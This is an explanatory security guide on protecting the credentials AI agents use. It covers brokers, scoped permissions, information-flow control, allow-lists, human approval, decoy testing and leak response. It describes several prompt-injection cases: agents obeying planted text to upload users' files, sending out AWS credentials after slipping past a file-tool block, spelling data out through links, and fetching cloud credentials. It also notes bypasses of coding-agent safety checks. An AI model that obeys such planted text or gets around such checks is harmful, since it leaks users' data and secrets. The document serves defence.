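Corvic's vault mainly checks where a request is going. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that also checks what the request does. Before it can act, the agent has to ask for a capability, a reference that stands for one kind of permitted action, such as sending one type of request to one address. These are much like the capabilities that Hardy preferred for his compiler. The broker compares what the agent asks for with the company's policy, then grants it, refuses it or asks for further approval.

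If the broker grants the capability, the agent receives a handle that expires after a set time or a limited number of uses. To use it, the agent sends it with the details of the request. The broker checks the request's type, address, size and content structure before adding the credential. The handle works only in the session that asked for it. Each use also includes a one-time number and the time, so the broker can reject a copy of an earlier request.

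CapSeal is stricter with SSH, a method of running commands on another computer. Its broker checks the other computer's identity, then runs the command itself from an approved template. If the broker only supplied the login and let the agent open its own SSH connection, the agent could run any command.

Jin and colleagues set four goals for the design: the agent never obtains the secret or anything equivalent to it, every use stays within the granted limits, nobody can replay an old request, and the log reveals any tampering. The design can meet these goals only if the operating system keeps programs separate and the attacker doesn't have full control of the machine.

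The researchers compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. In trials with prompts meant to make the agent reveal a key for a web service, both other systems leaked the key every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorised request, and all three completed every ordinary task.

These tests support the first goal for web services, although the design almost guarantees this result, since an agent can't reveal a key it never received. They provide no evidence that CapSeal's limits on use make a difference, because the systems without such limits also made no unauthorised requests. The prompts were also fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues found with other defences that attacks that adapt to the defence are a much harder test.

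CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. This nearly doubled the time of a web request, from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, but only because the test server was on the same machine. A request over the internet often takes tens of milliseconds, and the model may take seconds to decide what to send. This delay is therefore a poor reason to do without a broker. The larger burden is probably the staff time needed to write a rule for each kind of request, which the study didn't measure.

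### What stays in the sandbox

An agent needs a credential of its own to prove to the broker that it may use a connector. The company can make this credential much less useful than the ones in the vault. For example, OpenAI gives a sandbox a key that can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service. Code written by the agent can read this key, so OpenAI tells customers to keep their main application key somewhere else.

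*Inside Claude Managed Agents*, by the security company Pluto Security, examines Anthropic's service from the outside. It calls the vault the platform's strongest security property because the vault's secrets never enter the sandbox. But any program in the sandbox could read the access token for the outgoing proxy. The token contained session details and a list of the addresses the sandbox could contact, including six Anthropic addresses that the customer hadn't configured. Exposing this token is far less serious than losing a GitHub access token, but an intruder could use it to learn where data can be sent.

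Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a narrower access token for each session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's login.

This arrangement protected the user's credentials but not the user's files. An outside researcher showed that a malicious document could contain the attacker's own Anthropic key and instructions to use it to upload the user's files. Claude followed the instructions. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic was an approved address, and the files arrived in the attacker's account. Anthropic then changed the proxy to reject any request to Anthropic's API that doesn't carry the virtual machine's own access token. Other brokers need a similar rule, because an attacker who can't steal a credential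 may supply their own. CapSeal already rejects login headers that the agent supplies.

A new broker also doesn't remove old copies of a credential. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, has a proxy that substitutes placeholders, but it is off by default. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent's tools can still read any credential left on disk in plain text. A company that installs a broker should delete the copies its inventory found. It should also rotate each credential when moving it into the vault, because deleting every copy from old logs and transcripts is difficult.

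### Misusing a credential without seeing it

In an earlier example, text in a support ticket got the assistant to cancel someone else's order, and the broker attached the access token as usual. Checking the destination doesn't prevent this, because the request is going to the order system. CapSeal's check of the content could also fail, since a request to cancel the wrong customer's order has the same form as a legitimate cancellation.

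The broker can refuse such a request only if it knows whose ticket the assistant is handling and which orders belong to that customer. It needs to get this information from the ticket system, not the model, which may be following the attacker's text. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking each request against the rights of the user it is for. Another approach is to store a separate credential for each user, as Anthropic's vaults allow, so the service itself refuses requests for other people's records. This works for staff who have their own accounts, but many customers who write in through a web form will have no credential to store.

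Kenney and colleagues also advise asking a person to approve deletions, transfers and publication. People tend to stop reading such requests if they get too many. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its requests. Some of those approvals were surely correct, but a company should keep the list of actions that need approval short enough for staff to read each request properly.

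### The vault as a target

A vault puts many credentials in one place, and a thief who breaks into it doesn't have to trick any agent. Drift, a chat agent for company websites, shows how much can be lost. Its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen copies of these tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Google's threat researchers reported that the thieves then searched the data for more credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

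The customers could have configured their chat agents perfectly and still lost their data, because the weakness was in a store they didn't control. The 2024 intrusion at Hugging Face put its customers in the same position. Kenney and colleagues conclude from it that platforms holding many customers' credentials need to prioritize rotation, revocation and auditing.

Whether a vault is worth this risk depends on the alternative. Suppose a company has 20 agents, each with its own credential in an environment variable, and each credential has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the company loses an average of 0.4 credentials a year and has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of losing at least one. If it moves all 20 into a vault with a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss falls to 0.1 credentials a year, but the company would lose all 20 in a single break-in.

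With these invented figures, the vault is better on average, and would be as long as its chance of a break-in stayed below 2%. A company that could recover from losing one credential but not all 20 might still prefer to divide them among several vaults. The companies that used Drift faced an added risk, because a store that serves hundreds of customers is worth more effort to a thief than any one customer's vault.

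Building a broker in-house avoids that shared target, but the company's own code may be less secure. Anthropic found that the established software in its products, such as the programs that isolate virtual machines, held up, while the proxy its own engineers wrote let the user's files out. Most companies have fewer security engineers than Anthropic, so an established broker is probably safer for them, provided they give it credentials with narrow permissions. Jin and colleagues suggest running the broker in protected hardware, which should be hard to read even for someone who controls the rest of the machine, but they left this out of their prototype.

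An API key that gives access to a vault needs as much protection as the credentials in it. Anthropic's vaults never return a stored secret, so a thief can't download one. But Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that vaults belong to a workspace, and anyone with an API key for that workspace can use the credentials in them. A thief with such a key could start a session and have an agent act with those credentials. A company using these vaults should therefore put unrelated projects in separate workspaces and keep the workspace key away from every agent.

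Removing a credential from a vault may not stop its use. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential neither revokes it with the service that issued it nor ends a running session. Replacing a credential doesn't affect existing OpenAI sandboxes either, so a company that replaces one has to start new sessions. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, running sessions in that product pick up a replacement key on their next call. A company should keep a list outside the vault of the vault's credentials and how to revoke each one, because it may have to shut the vault down while it investigates a break-in.

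## Narrowing credentials and controlling where information can go

If a credential broker holds an administrator's access token, planted text can still make the agent use the administrator's powers. The company therefore has to limit what the credential allows and control where the agent can send what it reads.

### From an administrator's access token to one repository

Suppose the company with the ticket assistant builds a second agent, which reads the web shop's code and explains error messages to support staff. An engineer gives the broker her own administrator's access token for the company's GitHub account. The token lets its holder read, change, delete or reconfigure any of the account's 40 repositories.

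| What to narrow | Administrator's access token | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read, change, delete, reconfigure | Read |
| Data | All 40 repositories | The web shop's repository |
| Destination | The agent can contact any website | The agent can contact only the broker and the model's service, and the broker sends the token only to GitHub |
| User | Anyone who asks gets the administrator's rights | The broker serves only staff who may open the repository themselves |

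Four actions on 40 repositories make 160 permissions. The task requires only one, so the changes in the first two rows of the table remove the other 159. The engineer should create the new access token under an account that belongs to the agent, then revoke her old one if anything else might hold a copy. To check the result, she can try to read a second repository and to change a file in the first; both attempts should fail.

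An attacker can still plant text in an error message that a customer pastes into a ticket. With the narrower access token, that text could make the agent:

- read all the web shop's code, including passwords that someone deleted but that remain in the change history;
- look for flaws in the code and describe them in its answer;
- give support staff a false explanation, such as one that tells them to switch off a security setting;
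- send code out through any channel the company overlooked.

The attacker can no longer change the shop or reach the other 39 repositories. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends considering the worst outcome an agent can cause before somebody else has to decide. For this agent, that is probably disclosing the code, which nobody can reverse.

Some agents need write access. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains an instruction to disable a security test. The agent is allowed to open a draft pull request but not to merge it, so a harmful change has to get past a reviewer before it reaches customers.

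Permissions can't express every limit. OpenAI also imagines an agent that pays a company's invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, so the payment would go through, but renewing would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for. A narrower payment permission might stop this renewal but also block a legitimate invoice from the same supplier. The company needs a separate approval step for new commitments.

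### Limiting an agent to its user's rights

An agent that serves many people often has access to everything any of them might need. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that avoids this. In it, sales and finance staff share one agent. When a salesperson logs in, the login service records her department in her access token. The platform checks that token before her request reaches the agent and passes the department to the database, which returns only the sales department's records. Planted text can't change the department, because the model has no part in setting it.

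The design is weaker for document search, where the application filters results by a department label and an error in the application could skip the filter. For companies that need stricter isolation, AWS recommends separate document stores, each with its own permissions.

A user's rights may also be far wider than the task requires. If a finance director asks the agent to summarise an email that contains planted text, the agent can read whatever the director can. The company should therefore apply both limits by giving the agent only the permissions in *U* ∩ *R*, where *U* is the set of things the user may do and *R* is, as before, what the task requires.

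### The default role in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS gives programs permissions through *roles*. A program that takes on a role receives temporary credentials with that role's permissions. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its starter toolkit can set up a new agent, including a memory store, a container image and a role, with one command.

In November 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported to AWS that the toolkit's default role gave a new agent access to far more than its own resources. The role used wildcards, which stand for every resource of a given kind in the account, so the agent could read other agents' stored conversations, download any container image and start any other agent. It could also run code through any of the account's code interpreters. These have their own roles, so the agent could gain permissions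 that its own role lacked.

To read another agent's memory, an attacker needed the memory's identifier. Unit 42 found the identifier in a file inside the other agent's container image, which the default role allowed any agent to download. Designers shouldn't count an identifier as protection unless they also treat it as a secret.

In December 2025, Zenity Labs separately reported a way to steal these credentials, according to SC Media. A single prompt could make an agent fetch its temporary credentials from the internal service that supplies them to cloud servers. By February 2026, AWS had moved AgentCore to a stricter version of that service, but the excessive permissions remained until September.

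The February change made the credentials harder to steal but didn't reduce what a stolen one could reach. For about seven more months, an attacker who took over an agent by some other method could have reached the rest of the account.

AWS told Unit 42 that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Beginners need a toolkit that works the first time, and a role that is too narrow produces confusing errors. The toolkit could have met that need without using wildcards for the memory store and the image repository, because it creates both and could have named them in the role. A warning also works only if somebody goes back to a system that already works, and the engineer who left a password in the ticket assistant never did.

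An invented example shows how much the wildcards matter. Suppose an account has ten agents and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each of them in a year, independently of the others. With separate roles, the expected loss is 0.2 agents' data a year. With the default role, taking over any one agent exposes the data of all ten. The chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the expected loss is about 1.8 agents' data a year, about nine times as much. If the agents' defences differ, an attacker can also reach the most sensitive agent's data through the agent with the weakest defences.

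A narrow role limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described two flaws in AgentCore's software kit for Python, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. A specially written package name could run commands in the sandbox and expose the credentials of the role attached to it. BeyondTrust got past AWS's first fix. The sandbox's isolation held throughout, so the damage depended on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS.

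At its re:Invent 2026 conference, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity and credentials, ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports. Separate identities let a company narrow one agent's access without breaking another's, but someone still has to set those limits.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Permissions that look reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Chu notes that attacks on agents often cause harm by combining authorised actions that are each harmless alone. In the GitLost case, it was reasonable to let GitHub's agent read issues and post comments, and perhaps even read private repositories.

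That agent had all three parts of the lethal trifecta described earlier: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that the only safe course is to remove one of the three. When researchers have reported such thefts, the product's makers have usually closed the outgoing route. Users who connect tools from several makers don't get this protection, since no single maker is responsible for the combination.

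Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a rule for each session. An agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of the three properties. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changing things, so the rule covers the planted ticket that cancels someone else's order, even though no data leaves the company.

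The ticket assistant can obey the rule when it only writes summaries. It reads strangers' text, and the tickets contain private details, so *a* and *b* are both 1. Its summaries go to staff, so *c* should be 0, but the company has to check how the staff's software displays them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, those messages could include images from outside websites, and when the user opened a message, the request for an image could carry private data to an attacker. The assistant's summaries should therefore be plain text, without images or links.

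Now suppose the company wants the assistant to answer customers by itself. It has to read a stranger's ticket, look up an order and send a reply, so *a* + *b* + *c* = 3. Accepting tickets only from trusted senders would defeat the purpose of a support desk, and an assistant without access to orders couldn't say where a parcel is. The company could have staff approve every reply. That would satisfy the rule but save them less time.

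The company can reduce the danger without satisfying Meta's rule. It can let the assistant look up only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, and send replies only to the email address in that customer's account. Planted text could then make the assistant disclose only that customer's data, and only to that customer. The ticket system has to identify the customer from a login, since anyone can type another person's name into a web form. The assistant would still have all three properties in Meta's rule, so the company should keep human approval for refunds and other changes.

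An agent's access can also change partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first searches the web and then loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Any planted text is still in the context, but the agent can no longer send what it reads next to the outside. The opposite order would be unsafe because the private data would already be in the context when the agent went online.

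Meta recommends combining the rule with least privilege, and doesn't claim that the rule prevents mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only trusted text can still find a colleague's password and use it.

Splitting the work between two agents may satisfy the rule without making the system safer. If one agent reads the tickets and passes notes to another that can look up orders and send email, the attacker's instructions can reach the second agent through those notes. The split helps only if something limits what passes between them.

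### Labels on data and a planner that reads no untrusted text

*Information-flow control* limits where data can go according to where it came from. A program outside the model attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether an outsider could have influenced it and one for who may read it. When the system combines pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any of them was untrusted. Only people who may read all of the inputs may read the result:

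readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

Even with labels, planted text can determine the agent's next step. A second measure is to show the planning model only the user's request. Suppose a support worker asks the assistant to email the customer who wrote ticket 812 with the delivery date of her order.

1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program. The program will fetch the ticket, find the order number in it, look up the order and email the date to the address in the customer's account.
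2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs this program line by line. It fetches the ticket and labels the text as untrusted, with the staff and the customer, Ana, as its permitted readers.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns an order number. The interpreter rejects anything other than digits and gives the number the same labels as the ticket.
4. The interpreter looks up the order. Its delivery date may go only to people who are permitted readers of both the ticket and the order.
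5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks that the recipient is a permitted reader of the date.

If the ticket contains planted text, the second model may return the number of another customer's order. Only the staff and the order's owner, Ben, may read that order. Because the staff are the only people allowed to read both the ticket and the order, the interpreter blocks the email that would send Ana the date, and the attack obtains nothing even though it fooled the model.

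CaMeL, a design of this kind, turns a user's request into code in a restricted language similar to Python, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Its interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the security policy as the code runs. The brief describes the guarantee as deterministic. An attacker who rewords the planted text a thousand times is refused every time, whereas a filter that catches 99% of attacks will probably miss one before long.

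The guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. Planted text could still make the second model return the number of another of Ana's orders, so she would get the wrong delivery date. A policy that lists every employee as a permitted reader of everything would stop very little within the company. Someone also has to label each source of data correctly and update the labels when people change jobs.

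The design also makes the agent less useful. If the support worker asks the assistant to carry out the request in ticket 812, the planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in text it must not read. The company can offer a few fixed plans, such as one for refunds and one for late deliveries, and let the second model choose among them. An attacker can then influence which plan is chosen but can't add a new one.

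Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 requests a month, the design can't complete 10% of them, and a person needs six minutes to handle each of those. The company then loses ten hours of staff time a month. That seems worthwhile to protect a database of customers' orders, but not for an agent that reads only public web pages. A company can measure the tradeoff for its own assistant by running old tickets through it with and without the restrictions, then counting the tasks it completes and the planted attacks that succeed.

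### Lists of approved addresses

An outbound allow-list is much simpler because it doesn't track any data. It lists the addresses an agent may contact and blocks the rest. A company can usually set one up in an afternoon, and most legitimate tasks still work. Willison considers the outgoing route generally the easiest of his three conditions to remove.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts outgoing requests. OpenAI warns that planted text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at higher risk and accepts that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

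Allow-lists have failed when an attacker could collect stolen data at an approved address. The default allow-list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a website where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Researchers at PromptArmor used this website to show that planted text could get the agent to send out a user's AWS credentials. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to the credentials file, but the agent read it with an ordinary command.

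Salesforce's list of approved domains for its own agent included one that had expired. Researchers at Noma bought the domain and received customers' email addresses through it. In the similar case described earlier, files left Anthropic's Claude Cowork through an approved address belonging to Anthropic itself.

Even a request without any visible data can carry information. Claude's tool for opening web pages could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This prevented Claude from adding private data to an address. But Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out its user's name by following the link for each letter in turn. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

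For each approved address, the company should find out who controls it, whether strangers can receive or read anything sent there, and when its registration expires. If the agent only needs to download from a site, the broker can also block requests that upload data. Some approved addresses will always be risky, such as GitHub for an agent that answers public issues. For those, the company has to rely on limiting what the agent can read.

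### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person can judge things that an allow-list can't, such as whether a refund makes sense, but only by reading the request properly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test of how often people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

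Auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. In this test, using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and people hired for a study may care less about a dangerous command than people working on their own computers. People might also be more careful if they saw three requests a day instead of 50 an hour. Still, a bias would have to be large to explain a refusal rate of 13.6%, and the decline during a session fits the complaint that people click through requests.

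An 89% block rate also lets through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic cites a separate test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario always have the same outcome, the limit rises to about 4%. Willison finds the result encouraging but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious software package whose instructions look like a normal step in running a project's tests.

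Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports advice from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They recommend blocking every tool call that no rule permits. High-impact actions should go to a person regardless of the software's confidence, while low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high.

The rules have to examine the command that will run. Adversa AI found a way past the safety checks of ten of 11 open-source coding agents, according to O'Reilly. Those checks read the command as the agent wrote it, but the command line rewrites some commands before running them. A person can also approve the wrong thing if they see only what the agent wrote. An approval request should show the final action, such as "refund £300 to this customer", and the person should get the details from the order system,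 not from the agent's description.

An allow-list suits frequent, routine traffic because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it can't stop a harmful message to an approved address. A person asked to approve each message may notice the harm if such requests are rare. Neither control removes data the agent has already read. If the agent has loaded 500 customers' records into its context to draft one email, rejecting the email leaves the records in the transcript.

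### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, released a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. Two of its categories, "Identity and Privilege Abuse" and "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", cover most of the cases in this section. OWASP can't require companies to follow the list, and a company that uses it to check its agents' roles still has to decide how narrow each role should be.

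NIST has long-standing guidance on access control, including a document on *zero trust*, the principle that a program gets no access merely because it runs inside the company's network. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's older security frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure around agents, but warns that common login standards such as OAuth assume predictable software acting for one user or machine. NIST has started an initiative on standards for agents. OpenAI cites a proposed internet standard for agents' logins, but in August 2026 this was still an individual draft without official status.

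In an article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C relays a more specific rule, that a model should have only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This is hard to apply to an agent that reads 20 strangers' web pages to answer one question. Applied strictly, the rule would leave the agent with only the privileges all 20 strangers share, which is probably none.

Least privilege is hard to apply when it is unclear where a task begins and ends. For example, an agent that updates a calendar every morning could get new permission each day or keep one permission for a year. One option is to grant access only when a step requires it and remove it immediately afterward. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a promising idea that still needs research, partly because it makes recurring tasks awkward.

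Most companies are far from that. O'Reilly cites a January 2026 CyberArk survey of 500 US security practitioners, in which 1% had fully introduced temporary privileged access and 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was permanent. In a Delinea survey, 74% of organisations said that programs and agents need permanent access to keep services running. Both companies sell products for managing access, so they benefit if the problem looks large. But the concern about keeping services running is reasonable, because an agent whose permission expires overnight may stop working until someone renews it.

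A company can give an agent permanent access without making that access broad. The ticket assistant could have standing permission to read the orders of the customer who wrote the current ticket and to reply to the address in that customer's account. Refunds above a set amount would need a person's approval, and would wait until morning if nobody were awake to give it.

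## Testing for exposure and responding to a leak

A company that has narrowed the ticket assistant's access still doesn't know whether the restrictions work. An old copy of the administrator's password may be in a folder that nobody listed, or a tool may print the access token whenever a lookup fails. To find out, the company can plant credentials that would do no harm if leaked and see where they turn up.

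### Planting decoy credentials

A *decoy credential* looks real but opens nothing of value, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. The company should plant a different decoy in each place on its inventory, such as the standing instructions, the environment variables and the project's change history, so that a decoy found in a log can be traced to where it was planted. Most decoys should follow a provider's usual key format, but a few should be ordinary words, because filters and scanners often miss passwords like that. Someone should try each decoy once before the test to check that its alarm works.

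A decoy credential sets off an alarm only when it is used. The agent in GitGuardian's test used none of the credentials it found, so alarms on them would not have gone off. A company that plants decoys therefore also has to search for their text.

For vulnerability details, the decoy can be a bug report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The report should contain an invented fact that survives if a model rewords the report, such as the name of a web page mentioned nowhere else. If the company's server receives a request for that page, the report has probably leaked.

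Decoys are worth keeping after the test. Microsoft urges companies to use them against attacks run by AI agents, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX*. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded attackers' agents for about a month in autumn 2026. The agents were looking for credentials to commercial AI models, and the attackers used stolen keys to pay for more searches. An untouched decoy is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a thief may take one real credential and never touch the decoy.

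### Ordinary runs, hostile runs and a positive control

The company should test a copy of the system that has decoys in place of every real credential. An engineer should first confirm that the copy can reach the internet only through a proxy that records traffic. This check would have caught Irregular's mistake in the Gemini test. The test then has four steps:

1. Run ordinary tasks drawn at random from old tickets. Make the login expire or a file go missing in some of them, because agents most often look for other credentials when something blocks them.
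2. Run hostile tasks. Ask for the secrets directly, and plant text in everything an outsider can write. Someone should revise the text after each failure, since a fixed set of attacks can make a weak defence look strong.
3. After each run, search the answers, logs, saved memory and outbound traffic for every decoy. Include encoded, reversed and split forms, which a search for the exact text would miss.
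4. Record each alarm, and whether the agent finished its task.

An agent that can't start its tools leaks nothing, so a test that counts only leaks would pass it. The test needs a *positive control*, which is a run with a known expected result. For example, the agent should be able to look up an order in the same set-up. In another run, an engineer puts a decoy in the prompt and asks the agent to repeat it. The search should then find the decoy in both the answer and the log. The engineer should also try the hostile text on a version without the safeguards. If the text fails there too, its failure against the real version is no evidence that the safeguards work.

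### What clean runs can prove

As with repeated attacks, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a leak in each. With a leak rate of 1%, 300 runs would all be clean only 4.9% of the time. A company that sees no leaks in 300 runs can therefore put the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the highest rate that is still plausible is

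*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean runs | Leak rate could be as high as | Leaks this allows at 200 tickets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 10 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

Three hundred test runs without a leak are weak evidence that an assistant handling 200 tickets a day won't leak, but they may be enough for an agent that runs once a week. Few companies will pay for 30,000 runs. Removing the credential is usually cheaper, and it makes any remaining leaks matter less.

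Only runs in which the agent did its work should count. If it stopped at the login page in 60 of the 300 runs, the limit based on the other 240 is about 1.2%. Repeats of the same task also count for less than new tasks, as in the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, so 60 tickets run five times each may provide no more evidence than 60 runs. One leak in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. After fixing the cause, the company has to restart the count, because rerunning a test until it happens to pass would make the confidence level meaningless.

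This calculation suits ordinary runs, because future tickets will resemble past ones. Attackers don't choose their texts at random, so 300 clean hostile runs support a claim only about the texts tested. For hostile runs, it is more informative to report how long a skilled tester kept revising the attack without success.

### Five minutes from search to theft

Attackers now use agents to find and use leaked credentials, as Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported on 5 November. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes the fastest part of the case Microsoft reported, in which an agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret and logged in as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's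 service for storing credentials. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

Help Net Security attributes this theft to ARTEX, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it to agents in general. Microsoft's summary attributes the searches to ARTEX and what followed only to attackers' agents, which is compatible with either account. In both accounts, the owner of a leaked credential has the same few minutes to respond.

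Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. The time is also measured from the start of the search, not from the leak. The secret may have been public for months, long enough for its owner to have revoked it. The case shows how fast an agent can use a credential, but not how soon after a leak an agent will find it.

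The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. These were presumably the fast ones, so three hours isn't an average. The tool produces a lot of suspicious traffic, but it works so quickly that defenders have little time to organise a response. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI's advice includes scanning for exposed secrets and applying least privilege.

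Many owners are far slower than this. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It also retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. At a steady rate, that would mean owners revoked about 12% a year.

GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. The 28.65 million figure counts detections, so multiplying it by 64% would not give a reliable estimate of how many still work. The retest left out credentials that their owners had revoked before GitGuardian first checked them, so it probably overstates how often owners neglect a leak. Even so, the gap between minutes and years is too large for these problems to explain. Most companies would gain more from revoking old leaked credentials than from cutting their response time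 from 40 minutes to 20.

### How long an access token should last

An expiry date limits the damage when nobody notices a leak. An access token stolen at a random moment in its lifetime *L* remains valid for another *L*/2 on average. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days, or 2,160 times as long, for a 90-day token.

The average is less useful when the thief is fast. If the thief needs *t* minutes to reach the data, the chance that the access token lasts long enough is 1 − *t*/*L*. The table sets *t* to five minutes.

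| Lifetime | Average time left | Chance that five minutes remain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 92% |
| 90 days | 45 days | Over 99.9% |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from 90 days to an hour therefore barely reduces the chance that such a thief gets something. It does shorten the time the thief can keep using the credential, and it makes copies in old logs and transcripts useless.

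Some attackers need a stolen credential only briefly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft shortens NuGet API key lifetime to improve supply chain security* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of NX Console, a programming tool. Users activated it 6,000 times in the 36 minutes before the tool's makers took it down. Publishing a package takes one successful request, and the package stays available after the credential expires. Microsoft has cut the lifetime of new keys for NuGet, its package service, from 365 days to 30, but it prefers a method that issues a temporary key for each publishing session and cancels it afterwards.

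Expiry also fails against a thief who can request a new access token. In November 2026, attackers added a credential stealer to two releases of Microsoft's software for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the stealer copied stored secrets and requested new access tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that it received any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder concludes that a machine able to request access tokens "is itself a credential". He still recommends making credentials on such machines expire within the hour, deleting the machine after each job, and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. That combination makes sense because a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, while the token's scope and the network limits restrict what the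 thief can do before it expires.

### The order of response

A leaked credential should be revoked, and whoever is on call should be able to do this without waiting for a meeting. Deleting the credential from the code isn't enough, because someone may already have a copy. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes the likely consequences of not revoking a credential. In May 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious packages. The packages were taken down, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials, and about a month later the same attackers seem to have used them to compromise 73 of its repositories.

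Revoking the credential may stop programs that depend on it, so the inventory should list those programs beforehand. The team should also cancel any access tokens a thief could have obtained with the credential, since replacing the credential doesn't cancel tokens that a service has already issued.

Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that the FBI advises saving login records and other evidence before revoking access, but without delaying urgent containment. If a stranger may hold a working credential, revoking it is urgent. Revoking a credential seldom destroys evidence, because services normally keep their login records after a key is revoked. Deleting the account or wiping the machine can destroy evidence, so those steps should wait until someone has saved the records.

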